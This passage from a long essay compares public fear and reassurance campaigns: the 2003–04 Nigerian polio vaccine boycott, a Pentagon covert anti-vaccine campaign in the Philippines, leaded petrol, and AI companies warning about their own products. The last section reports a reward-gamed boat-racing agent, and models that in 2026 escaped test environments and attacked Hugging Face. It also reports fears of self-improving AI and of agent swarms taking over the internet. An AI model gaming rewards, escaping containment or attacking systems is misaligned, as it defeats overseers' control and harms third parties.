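People in Kano had a specific reason to distrust Western medicine. During a meningitis epidemic there in 1996, the American drug company Pfizer ran a trial on 200 children, giving half of them a new antibiotic, Trovan, and half the standard drug. Five children given Trovan died, as did six given the standard drug, so the deaths do not show that Trovan was worse. The main complaint was about consent. Thirty families sued Pfizer in New York in 2001, alleging that the company had not obtained informed consent for an experiment on their children, and a Nigerian government panel called the study an "illegal trial of an unregistered drug". Pfizer replied that it had acted in the children's best interests. The case was in the news again in April 2003. Three months later Ahmed called for a halt to the polio campaign, and he cited the case.

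The fear of infertility also drew on a federal policy, adopted in the 1980s, of four children per woman. Some Nigerians, in the south as well as the north, suspected that vaccination was a secret way to enforce the policy. The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq had convinced many northerners that America was fighting Muslims.

The polio campaign looked strange to people who could get little other health care. According to Jegede, only 8 per cent of people in the north used modern health services in 2003, compared with 64 per cent in the south. Parents who struggled to get basic medicines at a clinic found strangers at the door offering free polio drops, when malaria seemed to them a much bigger problem.

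One objection concerned a real risk. In rare cases the live virus in the oral vaccine causes paralysis, and many countries without polio had switched to a more expensive vaccine made from killed virus. The Emir of Dutse, a traditional ruler, asked why Nigerian children should take a vaccine that was not good enough for American ones. The oral vaccine's benefit was greater in Nigeria, where children were still catching polio. American children were no longer in danger of catching it at home, so for them even a rare side effect could outweigh the benefit.

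A similar scare in Kenya suggests how much this background mattered. In 2015 Catholic bishops there called for a boycott of polio vaccine, also claiming that it contained the female hormone oestrogen, added to cause infertility. The boycott failed. *Did the call for boycott by the Catholic bishops affect the polio vaccination coverage in Kenya in 2015?* (2016) attributes the different outcome in northern Nigeria to low use of health services, suspicion of population control and the Pfizer trial. The two countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

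### Were the Nigerian leaders sincere?

The fear seems to have spread from ordinary people to their leaders. According to a northern newspaper that Kaufmann and Feldbaum quote, an emir told a meeting of Muslim organisations in July 2003 that his people believed the vaccinations were meant to depopulate Muslim countries. Some senior emirs tried to dismiss this as rambling, but Ahmed took the claim to the press. John Campbell, then the American ambassador, thought that leaders who could not control the popular alarm "gave in with some reluctance".

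A person who had worked closely with the polio programme was harsher, telling Kaufmann and Feldbaum that most people were sincerely concerned but that leaders encouraged them to continue the boycott for political reasons. The WHO official who spoke of a pawn took a similar view. Both sources are anonymous. WHO officials, who were trying to end the boycott, also had a reason to blame politics, because the other explanation was that they had failed to win people's trust.

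The work of Haruna Kaita, a dean of pharmaceutical sciences at Ahmadu Bello University in northern Nigeria, is the best evidence against a purely cynical reading. He led a team that tested the vaccine in India, and he announced that he had found traces of oestrogen. The eradication campaign replied that the traces came from impure water used in the test, and that oestrogen at the reported level would be harmless anyway. Even if Kaita's measurement was right, it was not evidence of a plot, but it gave people who already feared infertility a scientific reason to do so. He was still defending his work in 2011, long after the boycott had ended, which suggests he believed it, although he also had a reputation to protect. He told Ghinai and colleagues that year that the polio authorities had mismanaged a simple issue by refusing to discuss the science with northern Nigerians.

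Jegede also allows that the leaders were making a "conceivably genuine" attempt to protect their people. Shekarau and Ahmed had plenty to gain from the scare, but there is only weak evidence that they knew it was false.

### A test that northerners would accept

The federal government set up a committee in October 2003 and sent vaccine samples abroad for testing. Ahmed's council rejected the findings because it thought the committee had too few Muslims. The government appointed a second committee with members of another Muslim organisation, but the council rejected that too and asked for its own nominees. Ahmed also dismissed results from "interested parties like UNICEF". Parents could not test the vaccine themselves, so it was reasonable to ask for a tester with no stake in the campaign. But the council's rejection of other Muslims suggests that it wanted to control the testing as well as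 make it independent.

In February 2004 the two sides agreed to test the vaccine in a Muslim country, and state and religious representatives travelled to South Africa, India and Indonesia to watch the tests. Kaita's result from India prolonged the argument. But the Kano team came back satisfied with the vaccine made by Biopharma, an Indonesian company, and recommended it as the supplier for the northern states. UNICEF quietly redirected Indonesian shipments to Nigeria, and Kano's officials could now say that they were getting a safer product. Nigeria had been using Indonesian vaccine for years before the boycott, as Kaufmann and Feldbaum point out, so the vaccine was no safer, but people in Kano now trusted its source.

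Muslim authorities abroad also put pressure on Kano. The Organisation of the Islamic Conference, which represented 57 states, urged Nigeria to speed up its polio campaign, and senior scholars in Egypt and Saudi Arabia issued religious rulings in favour of vaccination. The prominent scholar Yusuf al-Qaradawi said that the same vaccine had worked in more than 50 Muslim countries. The WHO made sure Shekarau knew that pilgrims from Kano might have to accept the vaccine before travelling to Mecca, a requirement Saudi Arabia would be unlikely to impose if the vaccine were a plot against Islam.

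Kano resumed vaccination in July 2004, and Shekarau had his own daughter vaccinated in public. Nobody is sure what changed his mind. Some of the people Kaufmann and Feldbaum interviewed suspected a secret deal with the federal government, but others thought one would have leaked. The boycott may have stopped being useful to him. The Indonesian tests at least let him retreat without admitting he had been wrong.

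### The cost of the boycott

Confirmed polio cases in Nigeria rose from 202 in 2002 to 355 in 2003 and 782 in 2004. They kept rising after the boycott ended, to 830 in 2005 and 1,129 in 2006, partly because many parents still refused the vaccine, according to the CDC. Nigeria had about 3,100 cases from 2003 to 2006, compared with the roughly 800 it would have had at the 2002 rate.

The boycott did not cause all of that increase. A shortage of donations in 2003 had already forced the campaign to cut back to the northern states where polio was endemic, and after 2004 practical problems still kept the campaign from reaching many children. But the CDC blames the resurgence of 2003 and early 2004 on the suspensions and on an earlier fall in vaccination, which it attributes to the same false rumours.

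Laboratories can trace a polio outbreak to its source by comparing the genes of virus samples. CDC's *Resurgence of Wild Poliovirus Type 1 Transmission and Consequences of Importation* (2006) lists 18 countries that virus of Nigerian origin had reached since 2002. Ten were in west and central Africa, and one, Botswana, was in the south. The virus also spread from Chad to Sudan, then to Saudi Arabia and Yemen, and from there to Indonesia and Somalia. It caused 478 cases in Yemen, 154 in Somalia and 146 in Sudan. Indonesia, whose vaccine had helped to end the boycott, had 299 cases after ten years without polio. CDC's *Wild Poliovirus Type 1 and Type 3 Importations* (2009) raised the number of countries to 20 for 2002 to 2006.

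Some of this spread began in September 2002, before any state had suspended vaccination, and weak health services elsewhere made it worse. Polio re-entered 21 countries from Nigeria or India, and 13 of them had outbreaks lasting more than six months. In those 13, the median share of infants with the recommended three doses was 52 per cent, compared with 83 per cent in the other eight. Controlling the outbreaks linked to the boycott cost more than $500 million.

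The rumours continued after the political quarrel ended. The militant group Boko Haram, founded in northern Nigeria in 2002, has since spread them too, according to *Implications of conflict on vaccination in the Sahel region* (2025).

### A secret campaign against a Chinese vaccine

Reuters revealed the second campaign in June 2024, in *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic*. It found at least 300 accounts on X, then called Twitter, that posed as Filipinos. Almost all were created in the summer of 2020, and most of their messages centred on a Tagalog slogan meaning "China is the virus". One message told readers not to trust a vaccine from the same country as the disease. Others called Chinese masks, test kits and vaccines fake, or suggested that the vaccine might be rat poison.

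Soldiers and contractors ran the operation from a psychological warfare centre in Tampa, Florida. Its main promoter was General Jonathan Braga, who commanded American special forces in the Pacific. Chinese officials had claimed without evidence that an American soldier might have brought the virus to Wuhan, and Braga wanted to retaliate. China was also gaining influence by offering poorer countries masks and vaccines. In July 2020 Rodrigo Duterte, the Philippine president, said that he had asked China for early access to its vaccine, and in the same speech he promised to stop challenging Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. The United States had reserved its first vaccines for Americans. One officer told Reuters that, since Washington had not done a good job of sharing vaccines, all that was left was to "throw shade" on China's.

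At least six senior American diplomats responsible for the region objected that a health crisis was the wrong time to spread fear, but a secret 2019 order allowed commanders to overrule them.

The US command for the Middle East and Central Asia ran a parallel campaign aimed at Muslims, using more than 150 fake accounts. Its posts claimed that the Chinese vaccine contained pork gelatin and was therefore forbidden under Islamic law. One image showed a Chinese flag used as a curtain to keep a group of Muslim women from seeing pigs stuck with syringes. Sinovac, the vaccine's maker, said it used no pig products, and many Islamic authorities held that Muslims could take a life-saving vaccine even if it contained them. An Arabic post also called the Russian vaccine ineffective.

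Facebook easily detected the accounts on its platforms and complained to the Pentagon, the US defence department, in the summer of 2020. The military promised to stop spreading propaganda about COVID but continued. After Joe Biden became president in January 2021, Facebook took its complaint to his National Security Council, which ordered an end to all anti-vaccine messages that spring. Some posts continued through April.

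### What the Pentagon admitted

A senior defence official acknowledged to Reuters that the military had secretly disparaged China's vaccine in the developing world. The Pentagon went further in a reply to the Philippine government, described in a document dated 25 June 2024. According to Interaksyon's *U.S. told Philippines it made 'missteps' in secret anti-vax propaganda effort* (2024), the Pentagon admitted sending Filipinos messages that questioned Sinovac's safety and effectiveness, conceded "some missteps", and said its messages about COVID vaccines had stopped in August 2021. At a Philippine Senate committee hearing, also on 25 June 2024, the committee's head, Imee Marcos, called the campaign "evil, wicked, dangerous, unethical".

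A Pentagon spokesman denied that the military was responsible for the Philippine posts Reuters had published, but would not say whether contractors were. Reuters had identified those accounts by matching them to descriptions from former officials, and X removed them as a coordinated network after examining its own data. The evidence for the accounts aimed at Muslims is stronger, because X traced them to Tampa through IP addresses and browser data. There is no real doubt that the Pentagon ran such a campaign, but it is less certain who wrote each of the Philippine messages.

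The Pentagon later withdrew parts of the 2019 order, and commanders must again work closely with American diplomats. Its auditors also criticised the main contractor, General Dynamics IT, for doing too little to hide where the accounts came from. In February 2024 the company won a $493 million contract to continue providing secret influence services.

### What is known about the effect

Nobody knows how many Filipinos refused a vaccine because of the campaign, or whether anyone died as a result. Reuters could not establish how many people saw the posts. Together, the accounts had tens of thousands of followers, fewer than one for every thousand Filipinos, although other users may have shared the posts.

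The campaign could have done serious harm. Sinovac's vaccine was the main one available in the Philippines for about a year, so people who refused it often had no alternative. It prevented 51 per cent of symptomatic cases and all severe ones in a large Brazilian trial, according to WHO guidance quoted by Common Dreams, an American news site. By June 2021 only 2.1 million of the country's 114 million people were fully vaccinated, and Duterte was threatening to jail anyone who refused.

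However, several other causes could explain that low figure. Vaccinations had started only in March, and supplies were limited. The Philippines had also had its own vaccine scandal. In 2016 the government began giving schoolchildren Dengvaxia, a new dengue vaccine. The next year its maker, Sanofi, announced that the vaccine could increase the risk of severe dengue in children who had never had the disease. Vaccination rates in general then fell sharply, as *Medical knowledge, political tension, and social relevance* (2025) recounts, and outbreaks of measles and polio followed. A presentation in *Proceedings of the second annual dengue endgame summit* (2025) linked the scandal to lower acceptance of COVID vaccines.

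*Topic Modeling, Clade-assisted Sentiment Analysis, and Vaccine Brand Reputation Analysis* (2021), a study of Philippine Facebook comments, found that Pfizer's vaccine had a fairly good reputation, while Sinovac's and AstraZeneca's had bad ones. Reuters does not report any American messages against AstraZeneca's vaccine, a Western product, so Filipinos evidently came to distrust that brand without the Pentagon's influence.

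Later research has not settled the question. *Digital health misinformation in Southeast Asia*, a systematic review from November 2026, includes a Philippine survey of 157 people who remembered information that discouraged vaccination. All of them had been vaccinated anyway, so the survey could not measure how many other people the information had deterred.

### An open campaign and a hidden one

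Ahmed and Shekarau spoke under their own names, so their opponents knew whom to persuade. Ibrahim Gambari, the UN envoy, could ask both men to suppose that they were wrong, and Nigerians could take the governor's quarrel with the president into account. Filipinos who read a warning that seemed to come from a neighbour could not consider the American interest behind it, because they did not know about it. Readers of Harold Brown's circulars against alternating current similarly did not know that Edison's company was helping him. The public learned who was behind the messages in the Philippines only in 2024, too late to help anyone decide whether to be vaccinated.

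The evidence of bad faith is also much stronger in the American case. "We were looking at how we could drag China through the mud," a senior officer told Reuters. In mid-2020 the campaign called the Chinese vaccine fake while it was still in trials, when an honest sceptic could have told people to wait for the results. It was still warning Muslims about pork in April 2021. The Nigerian leaders put children in their own communities at risk, which is at least some reason to think they believed the warning, whereas the American officers were risking the lives of people outside their own communities.

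Both campaigns drew on a real medical scandal. Ahmed shared the anger over the Pfizer trial, while the Pentagon exploited a distrust of vaccines that it had no part in creating. That distrust persists in the Philippines, where more than 7 million people accepted the vaccine and about 230,000 declined it during a measles and rubella campaign in 2026. AFP's *Viral anti-vax posts fuel false claims about Philippine boy's death* (2026) links the continuing fear to the dengue vaccine and to conspiracy theories from the pandemic.

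The known harm is far greater in the Nigerian case, partly because polio is easier to trace. A virus sample from a child in Yemen can show that the infection came from Nigeria. There is no such test for the American campaign in the Philippines, so to estimate its effect on COVID deaths, researchers would need to know who saw the posts, who then refused the vaccine, and how many of them would have refused it anyway.

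## Leaded petrol and the selling of reassurance

False reassurance is the counterpart of the fear campaign. Someone who gains from keeping the public calm claims that a technology is safe, and it turns out to be harmful. From the 1920s, the makers of leaded petrol told Americans that the lead in car exhaust would hurt nobody. Some doctors correctly warned against leaded petrol at the start, but the makers sold it in the United States for more than sixty years.

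### A cheap cure for engine knock

In early car engines, the fuel often burned too soon and made a sharp metallic sound called knock. Engineers could have got more power from each gallon by compressing the fuel harder before it burned, but knock prevented this. On 9 December 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors (GM), found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped the knock. A German chemist had discovered this liquid compound in 1854, but nobody had used it commercially because it was so poisonous. Two to four grams treated a gallon of petrol and cost about a penny, according to *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005).

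In August 1924 GM and Standard Oil of New Jersey, now part of ExxonMobil, set up the Ethyl Corporation to sell the additive, tetraethyl lead. The du Pont family, whose chemical company manufactured it, held more than a third of GM's shares. Midgley had calculated in 1923 that leaded petrol could capture a fifth of the market and earn 3 cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year. The partners named the product "Ethyl", and a 1927 magazine advertisement lists its benefits for taxis, aeroplanes and racing cars without mentioning lead.

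The companies behind leaded petrol knew of other cures for knock. Two months before he discovered that lead worked, Midgley drove from Dayton to Indianapolis on petrol containing 30 per cent alcohol and told a meeting of engineers there that alcohol had "tremendous advantages and minor disadvantages", as The Nation (2000) recounts. Benzene and better refining also worked. Alcohol carried less energy per gallon, and a refiner had to add at least a tenth of the fuel's volume to match a few grams of lead. The companies could fairly have argued that lead was cheaper. Instead, Midgley told the American Chemical Society in April 1925 that tetraethyl lead was the only material available, although his own 1922 paper had listed alcohol and benzene as known remedies. That September, Frank Howard of Standard Oil wrote privately that benzene blends prevented knock at least as well as leaded petrol.

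### Deaths at three plants

The first warnings about leaded petrol came before it went on sale in February 1923. In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. The head of the service, Surgeon General Hugh Cumming, asked DuPont whether anyone had considered the danger. Midgley replied that the companies had considered it seriously. They had no experimental data, but he was confident that the average street would contain too little lead to detect.

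GM then paid the US Bureau of Mines to test exhaust from leaded petrol on animals. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) traces the negotiations through government files. GM asked the bureau to issue no progress reports because newspapers were "apt to give scare headlines and false impressions". Bureau staff left the word "lead" out of their letters in case the letters leaked. In August 1924 the Ethyl Corporation asked for the right to approve any paper before publication, and the bureau agreed.

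Meanwhile, workers who made the concentrated additive were dying, first at GM's plant in Dayton, Ohio, and DuPont's at Deepwater, New Jersey. In late October 1924, workers fell ill at Standard Oil's new plant at Bayway, New Jersey. Within a week, five of the plant's 49 workers were dead and 35 others had tremors, hallucinations or other severe symptoms. Victims snatched at imaginary insects, and DuPont's workers called their building the "House of the Butterflies". Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, gives 13 to 15 deaths at the three plants, while Kovarik's figures add up to at least 19.

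A Bayway supervisor told reporters that the men had probably gone insane "because they worked too hard". Midgley blamed them for ignoring instructions. He had taken a long holiday in Florida the previous year to recover from lead poisoning, but at a press conference on 30 October he washed his hands in tetraethyl lead and said he would be taking no risk if he did so every day.

The Bureau of Mines published its findings the next day, and the *New York Times* announced "No Peril to Public Seen in Ethyl Gas". Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading authority on industrial poisons, objected that the bureau had kept the animals' cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust build up. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales despite the findings.

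Some of the alarm was lurid. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, told newspapers that a single faulty car could spread mania along Fifth Avenue. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes a much better prediction he made in April 1925, that lead poisoning would develop "so insidiously" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed.

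### The conference of May 1925

Cumming called more than a hundred people from industry, labour and medicine to Washington on 20 May 1925. Howard told them that tetraethyl lead was an "apparent gift of God" because it would save petroleum. Robert Kehoe, a young doctor from the University of Cincinnati whom GM had hired the year before, made a more effective argument. He promised that the companies would stop selling leaded petrol at once if anyone showed an actual hazard to the public, but said they would not give up so useful a product because of opinions.

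This reasonable-sounding rule put the burden of proof on the critics, who had almost no data because leaded petrol was so new. Most of the measurements came from the companies or from the study they had paid for. A New York hospital director named Touart proposed the opposite, keeping the product off the market until someone had shown it was not poisonous. Most of the public health officials sided with Kehoe. Henry Vaughan, the president of the American Public Health Association, said that nothing in the big cities' health statistics would justify a ban.

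Ethyl had suspended sales that month, and Cumming appointed a committee of medical experts, who had about seven months to investigate. Their study, in Dayton and Cincinnati, compared 77 drivers and 57 garage workers who used leaded petrol with 36 drivers and 21 garage workers who did not, and with 61 men from factories known for their lead dust. It found some damage to red blood cells but no obvious poisoning. To estimate the public's exposure, the committee relied on an Ethyl laboratory test that seemed to show 70 per cent of the lead staying in the engine and half of the rest ending up in the oil, leaving 15 per cent to enter the air. Kovarik objects that an engine can store lead only for a while before the lead starts to come out.

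In January 1926 the committee found "no good grounds" for prohibiting leaded petrol. Its study had little chance of finding any, because all the subjects were working men and none had used the fuel for much more than two years. It could not have detected a poison that slowly harmed children.

The committee warned that longer experience might reveal chronic disease and urged Congress to pay for further research. According to *Ten myths about leaded gasoline*, many members thought their own study "half baked". But the public heard that leaded petrol had been found safe. Sales resumed that summer, and the Public Health Service left further research to the industry.

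### Why Kehoe thought lead was harmless

Kehoe did most of that research. He directed a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati that the lead industry had built for him, and he was also Ethyl's medical director. The industry paid his whole salary except for one dollar a year from the university, according to Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*. His case for leaded petrol had four steps:

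1. Lead in the body is natural. Kehoe found it in Dayton factory workers who did not handle tetraethyl lead, and later in farmers from a village outside Mexico City.
2. The body can cope with it. He had volunteers eat or breathe measured amounts of lead for months or years, and in most cases they came to excrete as much as they took in.
3. Lead is harmless below a threshold. Kehoe saw no poisoning in people with less than about 80 micrograms (millionths of a gram) of lead in each decilitre, or tenth of a litre, of blood.
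4. The public is far below the threshold. People took in about a third of a milligram a day from food and drink, by his estimate, and as little as a twentieth of that from the air.

Kehoe was right that lead occurs in the earth's crust and that the dose of a poison matters. But the Dayton workers breathed the air in a factory that used tetraethyl lead, and the Mexican farmers ate from dishes that contained lead, so neither group could show how much lead a person would have without industry. A balance between intake and excretion also does not show that the lead already in the body is harmless. Kehoe set his threshold by symptoms a doctor could recognise, so a child who only learned a little more slowly did not count as poisoned.

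The company may have already reached its conclusion about lead before Kehoe's experiments supported it. In a 1960 interview, Howard recalled that Midgley had talked "from the outset" about everyone's exposure to lead and the balance between intake and output, though Howard was remembering events of 35 years earlier.

Hardly anyone else was making the measurements Kehoe made, and this was a greater problem than his industry funding, which does not prove them wrong. In 1966 he told a Senate committee that most research on lead in the general population had come from his laboratory and that makers and distributors of lead additives had paid for it. Scientists who might have contradicted him had little support. In 1943 the physician Randolph Byers reported behaviour problems in 20 children who had survived lead poisoning. Lead industry officials offered him research money and, after he refused,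 threatened to sue. His research did not continue.

### Patterson's clean laboratory

The first effective challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology who was trying to measure the age of the earth. Uranium decays into lead at a known rate, so he could date a rock or meteorite from the amounts of each. But lead from the air, the water, his clothes and his hair kept getting into his samples. He built a laboratory with filtered air, purified chemicals and staff in masks and gowns, where he could measure amounts of lead that contamination had hidden from other researchers.

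In 1965 Patterson estimated that air without industrial pollution would contain about 0.0005 micrograms of lead per cubic metre. City air contained about 1 microgram, or 2,000 times as much. He also calculated that Americans carried roughly 100 times as much lead as people had before industry. He argued that Kehoe's "normal" level was only typical. Greenland ice cores later supported him. Snow settles in yearly layers, so he could date each slice, and the recent layers held far more lead than those from before the industrial revolution.

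Kehoe reviewed Patterson's paper for the journal that published it. He called Patterson "woefully ignorant" of the subject and suggested that he might be a "passionate supporter of a cause", but recommended publication so that others could see his errors. The recommendation is some evidence that Kehoe believed what he said, since a man who knew he was wrong would have had good reason to keep the paper out of print.

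Kehoe and Patterson testified to the Senate a week apart in June 1966. Kehoe said that Cincinnati's air contained no more lead than in 1937, despite all the new traffic. Needleman objects that the early samples had come more often from industrial sites, which could hide an increase. Patterson cited figures from a separate national network that showed lead in the city's air rising. He also reported that Americans in cities had 0.17 parts per million of lead in their blood, while those living elsewhere had 0.11. Both figures were far below Kehoe's threshold of about 0.8 parts per million. Patterson had shown that the lead was not natural, but not yet that such amounts made anyone ill.

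In a 1992 letter to Herbert Needleman, who had his own quarrel with the industry, Patterson described how companies and officials had responded to his opposition to leaded petrol. He recalled that visitors from Ethyl tried to "buy me out" with research money, and that after he refused, he lost contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute. He also wrote that some of his university's trustees tried to have him fired. The panel that the National Research Council assembled in 1970 to study lead in the air included Kehoe as a consultant and left Patterson out.

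### Lead in children's teeth

Needleman, a psychiatrist and paediatrician, supplied evidence of harm. Blood mainly shows recent exposure to lead, but teeth store lead for years, and children shed them. According to The Pump Handle, a public health blog, an early comparison found that teeth from inner-city children contained an average of 51 parts per million of lead, nearly five times as much as teeth from suburban clinics.

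Needleman and his colleagues then collected baby teeth from first- and second-grade pupils in Chelsea and Somerville, Massachusetts. None of the children had been ill enough for a doctor to diagnose lead poisoning. *Deficits in psychologic and classroom performance of children* (1979) compared 58 children who had high levels of lead in their teeth with 100 who had low levels. The high-lead group did significantly worse on a standard intelligence test and on tests of attention and of processing speech, and none of 39 other variables explained the difference. Teachers also rated the behaviour of all 2,146 children whose teeth the team had analysed. The more lead a child's teeth contained, the more often the teacher reported problems.

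A study of this kind can't rule out every other difference between the groups, and critics had a legitimate reason to examine it. But in the early 1980s a scientist working with the lead industry went further and accused Needleman of manipulating his data. Advisers to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) dismissed the charge. A second accusation led to an inquiry through the National Institutes of Health in 1991, and according to Kovarik, the idea came from a law firm that represented Ethyl. That inquiry also vindicated his methods and conclusions.

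Other researchers found the same pattern at even lower doses. *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* describes a study of more than 4,000 children in which reading and mathematics scores fell as blood lead rose, even among those with less than 5 micrograms per decilitre, a sixteenth of Kehoe's threshold. Researchers have found no level below which the effect stops.

### Taking the lead out

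The American phase-out of leaded petrol began before Needleman published his study of children, and a commercial interest helped it. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut other pollutants by 90 per cent. GM, which had introduced leaded petrol, wanted to do this with catalytic converters, which clean the exhaust. Lead ruins converters, so GM now needed unleaded petrol. It had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, after working on converters for at least four years. Yandle called this kind of coalition "bootleggers and Baptists", and in this case the remedy served both the carmaker and the public.

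In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol, and Ethyl sued. A panel of judges ruled for the company in 1974, but the full court reversed the decision in 1976, holding that the law was precautionary and let the agency act without proof of actual harm. This was close to the rule that Touart had proposed half a century earlier. By 1986 the lead content of American petrol had fallen by more than 98 per cent. Young children's average blood lead fell from 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996. Manufacturers were also removing lead from paint, so the removal of lead from petrol does not explain the whole drop.

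Poorer countries took longer to phase out leaded petrol. In 2002, 117 countries were still using it, according to the United Nations Environment Programme's release *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021). Algeria, the last of them, stopped in July 2021.

Estimates of the total harm vary widely. A 1988 federal report estimated that the move away from leaded petrol was bringing up to 2 million American children a year below the toxic level of lead in blood. The Nation magazine used this and other sources to work back to 1927, and estimated that about 68 million young children had toxic exposures over sixty years. This is a count of exposures, not injuries, and it depends on where officials set the toxic level.

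Deaths are harder to estimate. A 1985 EPA study put American deaths from lead-related heart disease at up to 5,000 a year before the phase-out. At that upper rate, a world of 8 billion people would have about 170,000 such deaths a year. UNEP says that ending leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year, about seven times as many, but does not explain its method in the release. Later research found harm at lower doses, which could account for part of the difference. The toll was very large by any of these figures, but 1.2 million is best read as a rough estimate.

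### The charge of hysteria

The tobacco industry also sold reassurance. In January 1954, after experiments had linked cigarette tar to cancer in mice, American tobacco companies published a "Frank Statement" in more than 400 newspapers. They said they believed their products were not injurious and promised to pay for research. Their internal papers later became public, largely through lawsuits. In one from 1969, an executive at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote, "Doubt is our product." In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies had deceived the public about the dangers of smoking for decades. The Nation calls the lead industry a model for the tobacco companies. Nriagu, more cautiously, says that the tobacco industry perfected a similar method. The two industries' methods are clearly similar, but each could have developed them independently in response to the same problem.

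People who defended leaded petrol often called their critics emotional instead of answering them. Howard remembered Midgley's argument about natural lead as "an answer to the hysteria". In November 1924 a *New York Times* editorial contrasted the "scientific" view, that there was no measurable risk to the public, with the "sentimental" one. At the time nobody independent of the industry had measured the risk. The critics dismissed this way included professors at Harvard and Yale who had studied industrial poisons for years.

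A company whose sales depend on public calm gains when people think its critics are hysterical, just as Edison's company gained when people thought its rival was deadly. An accusation of fear-mongering can therefore be as self-interested as fear-mongering itself, and listeners have the same reason to ask who is making it. Knowing who is making it does not settle whether the danger is real, since the margarine makers also had an interest in reassuring the public and were largely right.

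A speaker's sincerity is also a poor guide to whether a reassurance is true. Midgley must have known that lead was not the only cure for knock, because he had published others. Kehoe probably believed in his threshold, but his error lasted longer and did more damage, because for forty years almost nobody outside the industry had the money to check it.

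## AI companies that warn about their own products

The leading AI companies warn the public about what they are building, even though they have more money at stake than the makers of leaded petrol, who told the public not to worry. Their warnings are about *catastrophic AI risk*, the possibility that AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control. They mostly concern *frontier models*, those at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Critics on the right and the left say the companies profit from these warnings, but disagree about how.

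### From a Senate hearing to a call for a slowdown

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that AI could do great harm if it went wrong, and he proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models. Two weeks later he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also signed, along with hundreds of researchers, many of them at universities with no AI to sell. Amodei testified to the Senate that July and, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), said that open-source models, which anyone can download and run, were "going down a very dangerous path".

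Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, used stronger language in an October 2025 speech published as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). He compared the public to a child who is afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds only clothes on a chair. But AI, he said, was "a real and mysterious creature", and he was "deeply afraid".

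One of Clark's reasons went back to 2016, when he and Amodei worked at OpenAI and described a program that had learned to play a boat-racing game. The boat repeatedly circled through a target that scored points, crashing and catching fire, and never finished the race, because the designers had rewarded the program for its score although they wanted it to win. Clark thought that a language model rewarded for seeming helpful could go wrong in the same way. He also feared that AI, which had begun to write parts of its own successors, might one day want a say in their design.

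Clark made a more modest request, that the public force companies to release data on jobs, mental health and misbehaving models. But he also said that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", which a suspicious reader could take as a plan. He accused unnamed people of spending heavily to convince the public that AI is just a tool, so each side was already accusing the other of paying to sway public opinion.

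The warnings became more urgent in 2026. In June, Amodei called for mandatory testing of powerful models and for the government to have the power to block dangerous ones, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had escaped test environments and broken into real computer systems. In the worst of these incidents, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, another AI company.

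On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts on X reached more than 100 million people overnight. Coxon denied that the fear was a marketing stunt. The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* quotes him as saying that many executives and senior researchers sound sensible in the press but "express fear privately". If he is right, these executives are understating their fears in public, whereas people running a fear campaign would exaggerate them. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making models pursue the goals their makers intend, replied that Coxon was correct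 and that the company did not yet have a plan.

Within days Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. His first reason was that AI's growing ability to build the next AI, known as recursive self-improvement, had drastically sped up progress since about that summer. He also worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents, as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face but more capable, could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Altman agreed. Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

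Anthropic was meanwhile preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors had valued it at $965 billion in May, and by the time of the September essay it had confidentially sent regulators draft listing documents. On 19 November, ahead of the expected listing, Amodei spoke at Nasdaq's New York site. Eleven days later, he published his second essay on slowing down.

Both essays therefore appeared when Anthropic had most reason to impress investors. They also appeared soon after AI agents had attacked a real company, so the dates fit sincere alarm equally well. Amodei's change of mind about a pause suggests self-interest more than the dates do. He writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. That explanation is reasonable, but Anthropic also had more to gain from a slowdown in 2026, when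 it was ahead of OpenAI, than in 2023, when it was well behind.

### What Amodei wants in law

The September essay had three steps. Each frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside it, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would seek an agreement with China. In November, Amodei turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and proposed five principles:

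1. Companies would have to assess the risks of models they train or use internally, as well as those they sell.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the most advanced models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
3. Outside evaluators would work in each company with much the same access as an employee.
4. A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve later ones.
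5. The government could stop the training or use of a model whose capabilities had passed certain limits without matching progress in safeguards.

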